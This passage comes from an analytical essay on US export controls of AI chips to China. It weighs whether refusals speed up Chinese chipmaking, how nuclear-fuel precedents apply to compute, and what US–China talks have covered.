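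Buyers may object to being monitored as well as to being refused chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had hidden tracking or shutdown features, citing American proposals to put location checks in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features. Whether or not the regulators believed they existed, the episode suggests that a rival would object to built-in location checks and off-switches.

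### Does refusal speed up Chinese chipmaking?

A commentary in AI Frontiers points out that export controls create an incentive to find substitutes, and it predicts that Chinese companies will catch up in time. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy Chinese chips, because Nvidia's were better and came with software that engineers already knew. The controls gave Huawei customers it would have struggled to win otherwise. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to about 50%. He had an interest in defending Nvidia's sales, but the company did lose market share.

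The contrary view is that China would have built its own chip industry anyway. It set up a national fund for the industry in 2014, eight years before the American rules. When the United States offered the H20 again in 2025, Chinese officials steered companies away from it. By then, at least, more American chips would not have ended the Chinese effort. The earlier refusals to sell may partly explain China's distrust. That would be a reason not to have started the controls, but it doesn't show that resuming sales would undo the distrust.

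Much of the argument goes wrong by treating the controls as one policy. Refusing to sell China chips raises demand for Chinese ones, while refusing to sell it chipmaking machines limits how many it can make. Production figures suggest that the limit on supply was still strong in 2025. SMIC had surprised many people in 2023 by making an advanced phone processor for Huawei without ASML's best machines, but this did not show that it could make enough chips at a reasonable cost. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though he had an interest in giving a low number. For comparison, the cluster in the earlier examples has 20,000 H100s, a tenth of that number, and a single leading American company can buy several hundred thousand chips better than Huawei's in a year.

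Chinese developers have acted as if they were short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Still, 200,000 chips a year is plenty for the kinds of harm that need only a few servers. The controls can keep China from matching the largest American projects for some years, but they were never likely to do more.

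An offer to sell chips can discourage a buyer from building its own plant, as with enriched uranium in the 1950s, but only if the buyer trusts the seller. China and the United States do not trust each other over chips, and the three changes of direction in US policy in 2025 did not build that trust.

### What a refusal costs the buyer

A country that can't get an enrichment plant can still have nuclear power by buying the fuel, though it loses some independence and perhaps some pride. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States has pursued nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries on roughly this basis. Most countries could bear to lose nuclear power altogether because, according to AI Frontiers, it supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.

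Klyman and Piliero argue that no particular "mode" separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones. A model that helps chemists design drugs could help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and software that writes a firm's emails can write propaganda. Officials therefore can't withhold chips from the harmful uses without also withholding them from the drug research and the emails. AI Frontiers adds that AI is only one of many things that could make it easier to build terrible weapons. Another is an increase in the number of people with physics doctorates, which governments don't restrict.

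The comparison with doctorates is too broad, because it would count equally against controlling any general-purpose tool, including the machine tools and lasers that have been on the nuclear dual-use list since 1992. Those have thousands of peaceful uses, and suppliers still ask who is buying them. But the list works tolerably well because most buyers eventually get what they ordered. Refusing AI chips to a whole country is much more severe, and the more useful AI becomes, the more harm the refusal does and the harder the country will work to get around it.

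The usual reply is to control only the largest concentrations of compute. A rule that began at tens of thousands of chips would not affect a hospital that analyses scans or a university with a few hundred chips. Klyman and Piliero have doubts about the nuclear comparison, but they accept that governments could limit who builds the most advanced models. Governments could then offer the countries they restrict some of the access they lack, such as supervised time on large clusters, much as nuclear suppliers offer fuel services and multinational plants in place of national ones.

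This is the most promising way to make compute controls acceptable, and it brings back the idea behind Article IV. It has two difficulties that are much smaller in the nuclear version.

One difficulty is that the dividing line for compute would have to move. Uranium enriched to 5% will always need further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, but the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. A rule meant to contain that capability would at first cover a few giant companies and eventually cover universities too. If the line stayed where it was, buyers would still find the controls easy to accept, but the controls would gradually stop containing the capability.

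The other is dependence. A reactor runs for a year or more on the fuel inside it, and its owner can store another load, so a buyer whose supplier cuts it off has time to find a new one. A cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes, and nobody can stockpile computing time. A country that gave up its own large clusters in exchange for access to someone else's would need far better guarantees than nuclear buyers have, perhaps including clusters on its own soil that several governments run together. Some countries would accept that, but it is hard to imagine China or the United States doing so.

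### What Washington and Beijing talk about

Klyman and Piliero put the two countries' combined share of the world's AI compute at more than two-thirds, so an agreement between the two governments could cover most of it even if no other country joined at first.

The two governments avoided that subject in their early talks on AI. When officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI's risks, the Chinese side complained about American restrictions, and the governments announced no agreement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither meeting produced limits on chips or on publishing model weights. Trump and Xi discussed chips as a trade matter when they met in South Korea in October 2025, but Trump said afterwards that they had not discussed Nvidia's most advanced line.

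Klyman and Piliero suggest that the United States and China start with agreements on conduct. One would be a joint promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations, modelled on the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through hacking. Another could require notice of large training runs. Its model would be the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which restrained how ships behaved around each other without limiting the ships themselves. Such promises are easier to make because neither side has to give up any hardware, but they are hard to check because influence campaigns don't need large facilities.

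A bargain on the nuclear pattern would require China to let inspectors into its largest data centres, and the United States to sell it chips in return and keep selling them. American officials have treated chip controls as a way to stay ahead of China, so they would be giving up the advantage the controls were meant to protect. Nobody had to offer the Soviet Union a similar deal, because it already had the bomb.
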